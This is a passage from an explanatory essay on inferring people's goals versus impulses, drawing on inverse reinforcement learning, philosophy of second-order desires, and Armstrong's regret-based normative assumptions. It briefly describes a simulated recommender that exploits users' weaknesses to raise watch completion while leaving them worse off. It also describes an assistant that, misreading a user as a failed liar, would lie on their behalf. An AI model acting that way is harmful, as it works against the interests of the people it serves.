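# Using stated preferences, endorsement, meta-preferences and regret to tell goals from impulses

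## Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from impulses

Preference inference means trying to work out what people want from what they do and what they say about it. Economists use it to judge whether a tax or a pension rule leaves people better off, and AI researchers use it to build software that acts on a user's behalf. Both groups have mostly worked from behavior, assuming that people choose what they want. That assumption is often good enough, but it fails when people make choices they later disown.

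A person buys a donut every evening on the way home from work and says they wish they did not. A goal is an outcome that the person's behavior counts as aiming at. It may be the taste of the donut or good health, and what makes an outcome count as a goal is the question in dispute. An impulse is a cause of action that does not, or may not, count as showing what the person wants, such as the smell from the shop door. The person's revealed preference, which an observer infers from the purchases, is for donuts, but their stated preference, which they report when asked, is against buying them.

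Suppose the person adds, "I wish I didn't even want them." That is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences or way of deciding. Philosophers also call this wish a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have or to act on. Endorsement is approval of one's own desire or choice, usually on reflection, and the donut buyer does not endorse wanting donuts. If they considered their aims and reasons and concluded that they would rather walk past the shop, that conclusion would be their reflective preference. Regret is the feeling, or the statement, that they should have chosen otherwise, and it tends to come after they have eaten the donut.

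The purchases have several possible explanations. The buyer may have a weak will. They may love donuts and complain about them only because a friend is dieting. Or they may falsely believe, for example, that this shop bakes a low-fat kind. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a simpler case, in which a man takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Only prior information, such as the fact that he hates anchovies, makes the mistake the more likely explanation.

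*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions that drive revealed preferences away from normative preferences, the ones that reflect a person's actual interests. These are passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that play out over time. The donut involves at least the last of these, since the pleasure comes tonight and the harm comes later. Beshears and colleagues discuss six remedies, including asking people what they prefer, and expect to need several together.

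Mistaking impulses for goals matters more when a machine acts on the mistake. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a recommender that picks one video a day from a thousand. Some features of each video match the user's preferences, and others, such as cliff-hangers, exploit the user's weaknesses. When the recommender used both kinds of features, users finished the video about 77% of the time but ended up worse off than if they had done something else. When it used preferences alone, they finished 46% of the time and ended up better off. A system that counted only finished videos would therefore rate the harmful recommender higher. The simulation assumes that tricks hold attention without giving any value, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure real platforms.

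### Planners, reward functions and three absurd explanations

The sharpest statement of the difficulty comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into two parts. The reward function, R, is a formal stand-in for the person's goals: it gives each state and action a number. The planner, p, is the procedure, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into behavior. What comes out is the policy, π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if together they produce it:

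p(R) = π

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer a person's reward R from their observed policy π, usually fixes the planner in advance by assuming that people choose optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. Under that assumption, the donut buyer likes donuts, because random slips would not lead someone to the same shop every evening.

Without the assumption, the donut buyer's behavior is compatible with several pairs of planner and reward function. A sensible pair might combine a reward function that values health above sugar with a planner that gives too much weight to whatever is close at hand. Armstrong and Mindermann show that at least three other pairs, all absurd, fit the behavior just as well.

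One interpretation assumes a planner that ignores reward and outputs π whatever R is, so R can be zero everywhere. Under it, the donut buyer wants nothing and merely follows a routine.

Another pair combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action brings the most immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. If the person buys the donut, buying it scores 1, so the greedy planner buys it. Under this pair, the person is perfectly rational and their only goal is to do what they do.

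The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the least immediate reward. With the previous reward function negated, so that buying scores −1 and walking past scores 0, this planner also buys the donut. Under this interpretation, the person always picks the option they like least.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it is given. Behavior therefore cannot rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

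They also give a lower bound on the possible damage, measured as "regret" in the machine-learning sense of lost reward, not the feeling. Whatever an AI system does on behalf of a person whose planner is unknown, some reward function fits that person's behavior and gives the system at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why more observation does not help, and simplicity does not either

Watching the donut buyer for longer would not separate goals from impulses. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy π perfectly, including what the buyer does when the shop is shut or the price doubles. All the compatible pairs predict the same behavior in every situation, so further observation cannot distinguish between them.

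Observing behavior helps more when the agent is known to be rational. Econometricians have long known that even a fully rational agent's behavior fits many reward functions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of that work and of inverse reinforcement learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that one can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This reward function fits perfectly but explains nothing, much like the one in the greedy pair. With a rational agent, however, observing a second environment can resolve the ambiguity. If the consequences of actions differ enough between the two environments, the agent's behavior in both determines the reward function up to a constant. This works because rationality fixes the planner. Rawat and Rust conclude that inference needs strong prior assumptions about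 rewards and beliefs, and they find relatively little work on agents who are less than rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, which favors the simplest compatible pair, does not rule out the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R," to output the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair can be built from the policy with another short instruction, such as "give reward 1 for whatever π does." The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

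Worse, we can start with the sensible pair of planner and reward function, flip the sign of the reward, and have the planner flip it back before it plans. The behavior is unchanged and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell a donut buyer who wants to be healthy from one who wants to be ill.

One weakness of the argument is that complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, where the instructions that the argument treats as short really are short. They also conjecture, without proof, that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it must record exactly how strong each human bias is and where it applies. The main conclusion does not depend on this conjecture, since Occam's razor is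 useless here even if the pairs are almost equally complex. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make the razor useful.

We dismiss the absurd pairs because of what we already believe about people, and we did not learn that from watching the donut buyer.

### A better planner, and its limits

Perhaps we can assume something about the planner. Psychologists have a good candidate explanation for what goes wrong outside the donut shop, called hyperbolic discounting. The weight of a future reward falls steeply at first as its delay grows, then levels off. One common formula divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t.

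*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to go to a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit is worth 30. At home, the agent values joining and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it prefers this plan to staying away. Once inside the gym, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to leave. A naive planner doesn't foresee this reversal, so it joins and then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated planner foresees it and never joins. A resolute planner keeps to the original plan and exercises.

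So an observer who knows that a person discounts in this way can explain the unused membership, but may still be unable to recover the person's goals. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, barring a coincidence in the discount rates, every reward function has an alternative that produces exactly the same behavior in the same biased planner but calls for a different course of action once the bias is removed. Even with unlimited data from that environment, an observer who knows exactly how steeply the donut buyer discounts the future may not be able to tell what the buyer would do without the bias.

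### What people assume when they read each other

Yet people make such judgments all the time, about friends and strangers. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied how people do this in a setting close to the donut case. Their subjects saw a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, and the path that a fictional agent took to lunch. On one path, the agent sets off by the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. On another, the agent takes a longer route that avoids that store and reaches the cafe. Evans and colleagues also built a computer model that weighs combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting, and includes both naive and sophisticated planners.

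In the first experiment, 120 people rated ready-made explanations for an agent's behavior. They knew the agent had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen it go to the cafe twice. They gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the agent had given in to temptation on the short route and avoided it on the long one.

The second experiment removed that background and asked people to explain the agent's path in their own words, with 31 subjects for the short route and 40 for the long one. The paths were almost the same as before, but people mentioned temptation less and more often said that the agent didn't know a nearer donut store was open or just liked the second store better. Their explanations depended heavily on what they already believed about the agent.

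The third experiment bears most directly on the donut buyer. Fifty people saw an agent's three lunches, two at the donut store and one at the cafe by the long way round, and judged which place the agent preferred. Counting visits suggests a preference for donuts, and so does a model with no allowance for temptation, which must treat the cafe visit as noise. But 54% of the subjects inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the 59% probability from the model that includes discounting. The reported margin of 7 points includes an even split, and the textbook margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about twice as wide. The result shows that about half the subjects were not counting visits, but it cannot show that people reliably infer an agent's undiscounted preference, the one it has before nearness distorts it.

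The experiment also could not show that people were right. The agent was a line on a map and had no true preference to check against, so the model succeeded only in agreeing with people. Evans and colleagues list a better standard among the priorities for later work.

Observers also have to allow for departures from rational planning other than temptation. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg et al., 2016) makes a similar case for habit. Much of what people do comes from a history of reinforcement, so an observer who took every act for an efficient plan would often be wrong. Someone who has eaten the donut on a few hundred evenings may now be acting more from habit than from temptation.

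The impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people still reach judgments and often agree on them, then in Armstrong and Mindermann's view they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. People use these "normative assumptions" to choose between explanations that predict the same behavior, so the assumptions cannot be learned from that behavior. Gorman and Armstrong compare them to the labeled examples that a learning algorithm needs when most of its data is unlabeled. One of their examples is the everyday assumption that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing.

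Stated preferences, endorsement, meta-preferences and regret could each help tell goals from impulses, but each requires its own assumption. An observer can treat what the donut buyer says as noisy evidence of a goal only by assuming that people know their goals and report them more or less honestly. Endorsement helps only if approval on reflection carries more authority than a craving. Using meta-preferences requires a rule that what people wish they wanted may overrule what they want. Regret points to a goal only if it reflects a failure of the planner rather than, say, a bad mood.

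The impossibility result also applies to what people say, because speech is behavior. When the donut buyer says "I wish I didn't," that statement is part of the policy along with the purchase, and the planner that ignores reward can produce one as easily as the other. Armstrong and Mindermann considered using such statements but were wary, noting that people's assessments of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

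## Philosophical arguments about second-order desires and endorsement

The donut buyer says, "I wish I didn't even want them," but gives in to the craving every evening. Most listeners take health to be the buyer's goal and the craving to be an obstacle, though both desires belong to the same person. Since the early 1970s, philosophers have argued over whether, and why, the wish should have more authority than the craving.

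Someone who sides with a buyer's wish for health over a craving may be making any of three claims. The constitutive claim is that endorsing a desire makes its object a goal, so health is the buyer's goal because the buyer endorses the desire for it. If so, a sincere endorsement can't be wrong about the buyer's goals. The evidential claim is that buyers have goals whether or not they endorse them, and that endorsement is a fallible sign of those goals, which other evidence can overrule. The deflationary claim is that endorsement is one more preference, which an observer should weigh alongside the craving with no special rank, so a strong enough craving can outweigh it.

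### Frankfurt's addicts

The classic source for the constitutive claim is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). In *Desires and Beliefs*, Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014) credit this essay with the idea that people can identify more or less with their own attitudes. Frankfurt was writing about free will and wanted to explain how a man's own desire could overpower him.

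A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a donut. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. A second-order desire is also a second-order volition when the person wants a particular first-order desire to be their will.

A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. He wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he might arrange beforehand to make taking it impossible. An observer who gave him the drug because he said "I want to want it" would have misunderstood him.

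Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical addiction, all of whom will take the drug whatever they think about it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt argues that by taking sides in this way, the addict makes that desire "more truly his own" and can meaningfully say that the force that moves him to take the drug is not his. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

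Rostbøll explains that without second-order desires, it would be hard to describe the unwilling addict. He wants the drug, or he wouldn't be an addict, but he doesn't want to want it.

For preference inference, this means that taking the drug is an impulse for the unwilling addict and a goal for the willing one, though they may take it equally often. The wanton addict is harder to classify because he endorses neither desire. Frankfurt counts all very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, and he thinks adults act wantonly some of the time. If only endorsed desires counted as goals, a hungry baby crying for milk would not have the goal of getting it. That is a good reason to doubt that endorsement is necessary for having a goal, even if endorsement determines which of an adult's conflicting desires is the goal.

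Frankfurt says that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and he does not claim that these volitions are wise or moral. He also thinks people can be as ambivalent or self-deceived about what they want to want as about what they want. So even a defender of the constitutive claim has to allow that people may report their endorsements wrongly.

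### Preferences among preferences

Someone who prefers donuts, and also prefers not to prefer them, may seem to be contradicting themselves. In *Preference among Preferences* (1974), the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey showed that they are not. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions, which are statements that may be true or false. "I prefer eating the donut to skipping it" is such a statement, so it can take a place in the person's ranking like any other. If E stands for eating the donut, S for skipping it and ≻ for "is preferred to," the buyer's two preferences are:

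E ≻ S

(S ≻ E) ≻ (E ≻ S)

Some invented numbers show how one consistent ranking can produce both.

| | Eats the donut | Skips the donut |
|---|---|---|
| Has the craving | 2 | 0 |
| Has no craving | 1 | 3 |

Tonight the buyer has the craving, which makes eating worth 2 and skipping worth 0, so they eat. But they would be better off without the craving, because then they would skip the donut contentedly, which is worth 3. This buyer is not weak-willed. Taking away the donut but leaving the craving would give them the worst of the four outcomes.

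If we change the 0 to 2.5, the buyer would rather skip the donut even while craving it. When they eat it anyway, they act against their own ranking, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. Both versions of the buyer can truthfully say "I wish I didn't want them." To tell the two apart, an observer has to ask a more specific question, such as whether the buyer would like the shop to refuse to serve them tonight.

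The original numbers fit the deflationary claim. The wish not to want donuts gives the buyer a reason to weaken the craving, such as by eating a proper lunch, but it adds no reason to skip tonight's donut. Sometimes the higher desire is the one to give up. In *Wanting to Want* (1980), A. C. W. Bethel describes a person who wants a Porsche, wishes they didn't, and might conclude that they should give up the wish because it is spoiling their fun.

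In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected more broadly that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize what they think should be done and describe what they actually choose. He wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool."

Sen proposed a meta-ranking, which orders the possible rankings of a set of options. If the options are buying a donut, buying an apple and buying nothing, there are six possible rankings, leaving out ties. The donut buyer may act on a ranking that puts the donut first, yet place that ranking below one that puts the apple first and above one that puts buying nothing first. An observer learns more from this meta-ranking than from "I wish I didn't want them", because it shows which other set of wants the buyer would settle for.

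However, a person can rank the same rankings by health, by morality or by how much fun it would be to have them, and the formalism doesn't determine which of these an observer should use. Silva-Leander (2024), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, takes up Sen's critique by looking for alternatives to the axiom of revealed preference, the rule that links choices to preferences. These alternatives are meant to work even when people don't consistently maximize utility. Given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, any such rule must bring in a normative assumption.

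In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. One of his reasons was that a thoughtful addict may desire his high and hate himself for desiring it, and we would not say that he values it. Lewis added that something really is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. On this view, what the donut buyer would want to want after vividly imagining life with and without donuts counts for more than what they wish after glancing at the bathroom scale.

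Frankfurt's physician is an awkward case for Lewis's proposal because he desires to desire the drug but does not value it. Lewis's defenders could answer that a person who values something must want the desire for its own sake, and the physician wants the craving only to help his patients. The same restriction would exclude a donut buyer who wants to lose the craving only to win a bet.

### What gives the higher desire its authority

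Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why anyone has to care about their higher-order desires. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict only increases the number of "contenders." The donut buyer who wants donuts, wants health and wants the desire for health to win has three desires instead of two, and could be as indifferent to whether the third prevails as the wanton addict is to the outcome of his own conflict.

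If the buyer also endorses the second-order volition, we can ask whether they endorse that endorsement, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He argued that if a person wholly and without conflict wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on work, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. The person can then properly insist that the question of what they want at the third level doesn't arise. Watson found this arbitrary, because calling a commitment decisive seems only to mean that the person refuses to go on to higher levels. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds "self-imposed dilemmas" in Frankfurt's essay.

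Frankfurt gave a better reply in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the answer, and then check the check, but they can reasonably stop once they are confident that further checking would give the same result. Similarly, an endorsement is decisive when the person believes that more reflection would not change it.

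The comparison with checking a sum fits the claim that endorsement is evidence of a goal better than the claim that endorsement makes something a goal. Checking a sum makes sense because the sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it. If endorsement created the goal, there would be no right answer for further reflection to find.

By *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt was describing wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's desires, meaning that one has no active interest in changing them. Because satisfaction is not a further desire, it needs no endorsement of its own, and the regress stops. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a person may lack interest in changing because they are depressed or exhausted. A donut buyer who has given up resisting has no active interest in changing, but it would be odd to conclude that donuts have become their goal.

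Bratman looked for the missing authority in plans. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he argued that people have general policies about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. The donut buyer might have a policy of giving no weight to cravings on the way home. Unlike a passing desire, such a policy coordinates what the buyer does from day to day, and Bratman thinks this continuity helps make someone the same agent over time. An observer can look for signs of the policy, such as whether the buyer shops for apples on Sunday and returns to the policy after a lapse.

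But people can organize their lives around policies that harm them. Someone with anorexia may plan every meal around a firm policy of ignoring hunger, and few of us would conclude that the hunger is merely an impulse. A stable plan is better evidence of a goal than a passing wish is, but it can still be misleading.

Watson's own answer distinguishes desires by their source. Some come from a judgment that something is worth having. Others, like those that come with hunger or anger, arise whether or not the person sees any value in what they want. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, though he sees nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that they would say make up a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves.

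According to this view, the donut buyer first judges that health is worth more than donuts, and therefore wishes not to want donuts. The reasons for skipping the donut are also reasons for wanting the desire to skip it to be the stronger one. The wish is then evidence that health is the buyer's goal, rather than what makes it a goal. Behavior also matters, since Watson says a person who never felt inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, would not really hold it.

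Watson also allows for desires that a person values but ranks low. He contrasts a man who chooses celibacy as the more fulfilling life with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Only the first man believes he is giving up something good. An observer could ask the donut buyer whether a life without donuts would lack anything, and many dieters would say yes. For them, the pleasure of a donut is a minor goal, and only the excess strength of the craving counts as an impulse.

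Even Watson's view leaves open why a person's values deserve authority. He argues that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others, so nobody can coherently disown all of them at once. This explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that it stops in the right place. In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, who are conditioned to like their lot, might have effective second-order volitions. He concedes that indoctrination is as much a problem for his own theory as for Frankfurt's.

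### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery when his conscience begins to trouble him. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report his friend. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't go through with it and lies to protect Jim. Afterward he blames himself for being weak. Jonathan Bennett made the episode a standard example for philosophers in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), where he treats it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality.

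If a person's considered judgment determines their goals, Huck's goal was to turn Jim in, and his lie to protect Jim was an impulse. Most readers would say the opposite. This should worry Frankfurt because Huck's judgment seems less his own than the impulse does. The judgment is also morally worse, but that is not an objection to Frankfurt's view, since he never required endorsement to be moral.

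Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder develop this thought in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), where they argue that a person deserves more credit or blame for an act when the attitudes behind it are better integrated with the rest of the person's beliefs and desires. Huck's concern for Jim fits with much else that he feels and does on their journey, so he deserves praise for the lie, even though he disapproves of it. This suggests that an observer should look at the whole pattern of a person's life and treat what they say about their own motives as only one part of it.

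Watson's remarks about upbringing suggest one reply. A person raised to think divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even when they see no justification for staying. Watson says this guilt is no more a part of the person's values than an appetite is. Huck's conscience may likewise be a product of his upbringing and not part of his values. But the person in Watson's example has already concluded that divorce is justified, whereas Huck thinks he did wrong by protecting Jim.

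Alternatively, we can ask what Huck would endorse if he knew more and thought harder. He would probably come to approve of the lie, and Lewis's requirement of full imaginative acquaintance supports the same conclusion. But then we are relying on a prediction about an improved Huck, and the actual Huck's endorsement no longer has authority. The evidential claim handles the case more easily. Huck's self-reproach is evidence that he wanted to turn Jim in, but his conduct toward Jim is stronger evidence that he didn't. Likewise, if the donut buyer grew up in a household that treated every pleasure as shameful, an observer should give less weight to their disapproval of donuts, even if it is sincere.

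### Endorsing on impulse, and endorsing for approval

A person's endorsement of a desire can come and go with the desire itself. Watson describes desires that "color" a person's evaluations for as long as the desires last. At the shop door, the donut buyer may sincerely think that life is too short for diets, despite having thought the opposite at lunch and returning to that view by bedtime. Drugs and alcohol can have a similar effect. People can also reject a desire only temporarily, as when someone swears off dessert after watching a frightening documentary about sugar but changes their mind the next morning.

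Watson's remedy is to rely on what people say in cool moments, but those moments are not neutral either. He notes that we value eating partly because we get hungry, and that a being with no appetite could not fully understand the value we attach to dining. A buyer who has just eaten a large dinner may therefore underrate donuts for the same reason that a hungry one overrates them. Asking after the act raises a different doubt, because the choice may have changed the person judging it.

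A person's endorsement can also be stable but come more from other people's influence than from the person's own aims. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward system, proposes that human meta-preferences come mostly from a drive for approval.

Byrnes starts with an agent that lacks the innate signal he calls Approval Reward. Wanting something mainly makes this agent more likely to get it, so if it wants donuts, it will also want to go on wanting them, and its meta-preferences will reflect its ordinary preferences. People, however, often want candy and wish they didn't. Byrnes attributes the difference to Approval Reward. When we are paying attention to someone who is also paying attention to us, their pleasure feels good to us and their displeasure feels bad.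 The effect spreads to situations where we only imagine what they would think. Our friends can't read our minds, but the brain's reward system can respond to our thoughts, so it feels good to have a desire that would impress them. Byrnes concludes that the desires we endorse are, by and large, the ones our friends and idols would admire.

Suppose a person likes both reading in bed and walking alone. The person may call the reading an addiction that keeps them from their walks if their friends admire the outdoors, or call the walks restlessness that keeps them from their books if their friends admire learning. In the same way, the donut buyer's wish might mainly be evidence that their friends care about diets. Byrnes also rejects the common idea that urges come from human nature and considered desires come from reason. This rejection is hard to reconcile with Watson's view that judgments of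 worth are an independent source of motivation.

The theory has not yet been tested directly, and Byrnes describes the brain cells behind it as hypothesized. One reader of the post thought the concept was too flexible, because Byrnes even uses it to explain why someone saves for a car, saying that the saver feels proud of the plan from the start. The reader couldn't tell what this explanation predicts that others don't. Another reader listed drives that the theory seems to neglect, including curiosity, aesthetic appreciation and the desire to be known rather than merely approved of.

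A third reader, who described themselves as having been "pathologically selfless," wrote that they had replaced the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character type they chose. Afterward, they began to feel proud of doing things for their own benefit. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that people have some control over whose approval they seek. If so, that choice may itself express a goal.

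Even if Byrnes is right about where endorsements come from, endorsed desires could still be goals. Hunger comes from an innate drive too, and a person who took up running to impress a friend may still love it long after the friend has moved away. Byrnes's account doesn't undermine the constitutive claim either, because Frankfurt puts no restriction on the grounds for a second-order volition. It is more of a problem for the evidential claim. If everyone in a health-conscious office would disown donuts whatever their own goals were, we learn very little about one person's goals from hearing them do it. An observer could check whether the buyer says the same thing in other company or anonymously, but anonymity would not entirely remove the influence, because in Byrnes's account people seek the approval of an imagined audience.

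### The preference for following one's whims

People also sometimes endorse acting on impulse. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, a short post on inferring what people want, describes a person who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly predicts they will want apples again. A general wish to follow their tastes as they change would allow for the switch to oranges even though they failed to predict it. In a reply, a reader suggested that many people have a strong meta-preference for being able to follow their "illegible whims," and said they had not seen anyone model it well.

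Someone with this meta-preference may behave just like Frankfurt's wanton, since both do whatever they most feel like doing. But the wanton doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, whereas this person wants the freedom to act on their desires and would object to losing it. They also approve of their whims before knowing what they will be. Frankfurt discusses a similar case in a footnote, about a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves that person, without knowing what it is.

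The donut buyer could hold this meta-preference and still disown the donut, because a purchase that happens every evening is hardly a whim. An unplanned detour for ice cream on the first hot day of the year might be what they want to be free to do. If a helper asked in advance about each food, the buyer would say they had no wish for ice cream, and a helper who then blocked every unplanned purchase to protect the buyer's goals would frustrate one of them. The helper would also have to ask how the buyer wants to make such decisions. Some formal proposals give meta-preferences numerical weights, but that would not help if the only meta-preferences listed were about particular foods.

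## Formal proposals for learning from reports, regret and meta-preferences

Someone who writes a program to infer people's goals has to decide how much a wish should count against a craving, because the program must produce an answer from the donut buyer's purchases and complaints. Philosophers can leave that question open. Much of the formal work on it comes from Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone cannot reveal an irrational agent's goals. Between 2016 and 2019, Armstrong published a series of short online essays on the extra assumptions that would let an AI system learn from regret, other statements and meta-preferences. The essays contain toy examples rather than experiments, and he often says where they fail.

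### A sword, an iPhone and a complaint

Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017) gives the simplest example. A person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. We know that they would say "I'm happy with my gift" if they got the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" if they got the iPhone. Most of us would conclude that they prefer the sword, but very little of that conclusion comes from the behavior itself.

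Armstrong gives the person a reward function with four weights, any of which can be negative:

- α is how much more they value getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
- β is how much more they value saying "happy" than saying "unhappy," whatever they got.
- γ is the extra value of saying "happy" if they got the sword.
- δ is the extra value of saying "happy" if they got the iPhone.

The last three are there because speaking is an act like any other, and people may enjoy sounding pleased or sounding hard to please.

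Start with a rational planner, which always picks the more rewarding option. After the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy." The person does say "happy," so this difference can't be negative:

β + γ ≥ 0, and therefore γ ≥ −β

After the iPhone, saying "happy" is worth β + δ more than saying "unhappy." This time the person says "unhappy," so the difference can't be positive:

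β + δ ≤ 0, and therefore −β ≥ δ

Putting the two together gives:

γ ≥ −β ≥ δ

This result doesn't depend on the weight α, because the person doesn't choose the gift and their behavior depends only on the rewards for saying things. If β is 0, γ is 1 and δ is −1, a rational person will speak as this one does whether α is 10 or −10. If α is −10, they would much rather have had the iPhone but enjoy telling people the opposite.

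Armstrong now adds the normative assumption that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about reward. The person complained about the iPhone but not the sword, so α ≥ 0. All of the evidence that they prefer the sword comes from this step.

The assumption still doesn't establish that the person is rational. An anti-rational planner, which always picks the worse option, reverses the inequalities about speech:

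γ ≤ −β ≤ δ, with α ≥ 0 as before

Someone who fits this description prefers the sword but wants to hide that preference by saying "unhappy" after getting the sword and "happy" after getting the iPhone. Because they always do the opposite of what they want, they tell the truth both times.

Someone choosing the next gift doesn't need to know whether the person is honest or a failed liar, since the person wants a sword either way. The difference would matter to an assistant that writes the person's thank-you letters, because if it took them for a failed liar, it would try to help by lying on their behalf.

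### Repeated choices and the trouble with context

Suppose the person can also do something to make the sword more likely, such as dropping hints before a birthday. If they hint at a sword and later say they wanted one, they seem rational. If they do all they can to avoid the sword and then say they wanted it, the assumption about regret implies that they are anti-rational. But hinting and speaking are separate decisions, and a planner might be good at one and bad at the other, so our failed liar could be an expert at dropping hints.

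Fixing α at zero or above rules out the sign-flipped explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, under which a person who hints at swords wants iPhones and always works against themselves. Simplicity, which was useless in that argument, now begins to help. The person may be rational throughout, or rational in some situations and perverse in others, but every explanation of the second kind needs an extra rule to say where the change happens. If we repeat the experiment with other gifts and other ways of getting them, and the person's actions keep agreeing with their complaints, Armstrong thinks we can conclude that they are most likely rational.

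His example leaves out the reward-ignoring planner, which fits this behavior as it fits any other. But if we assume that α ≥ 0, even an observer who adopted that planner would conclude that the person prefers the sword.

Armstrong's answer to whether the regret assumption is a good one is "kinda." People don't express regret with the same honesty to everyone. They may be speaking privately, or to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed them the present, or they may be thinking of a different gift. An accurate assumption would need a long list of the conditions under which stated regret is reliable. If we replace that list with a vague "it depends on the context," we can count any awkward complaint as politeness and any awkward choice as a lapse. Then we are again comparing complicated stories about noise and bias, and we can't use simplicity to pick the right one.

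He adds that the assumption needs others to balance it, since a system that only minimized regret might steer the donut buyer toward the life they would complain about least, which could be very dull.

What the person regrets also matters. In a follow-up, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong separates regret about an outcome from regret about an action. If the donut buyer learns that the donuts were never low-fat and regrets not knowing, that tells us about the reward function, and the planner may have done well with the information it had. If the buyer says, "I knew it was a mistake while I was paying," the complaint is about the planner, so an observer trying to identify impulses should look for complaints of this kind.

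### The donut buyer in probabilities

So far, an observer has either believed a statement of regret or not. Armstrong notes that a normative assumption can instead adjust the observer's starting probabilities for different explanations, or add a step when the observer updates them. The two methods are equivalent in principle, though one may be much easier to compute.

We can apply this to the donut buyer with some invented numbers. Suppose the goal is either health or donuts, and that the nightly purchases are equally likely in both cases, so we start with even odds. Someone whose goal is health has a 0.7 chance of saying "I wish I hadn't" after eating a donut, and someone whose goal is donuts has a 0.2 chance. The buyer says it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that their goal is health becomes:

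(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.78

One remark has taken us from even odds to fairly confident. But we have overlooked people who want donuts and also want to look healthy. Suppose they are as common as the other two types and say "I wish I hadn't" as often as the health seekers, with a probability of 0.7. Each type now starts at one third, and the probability of health after the remark is:

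0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.44

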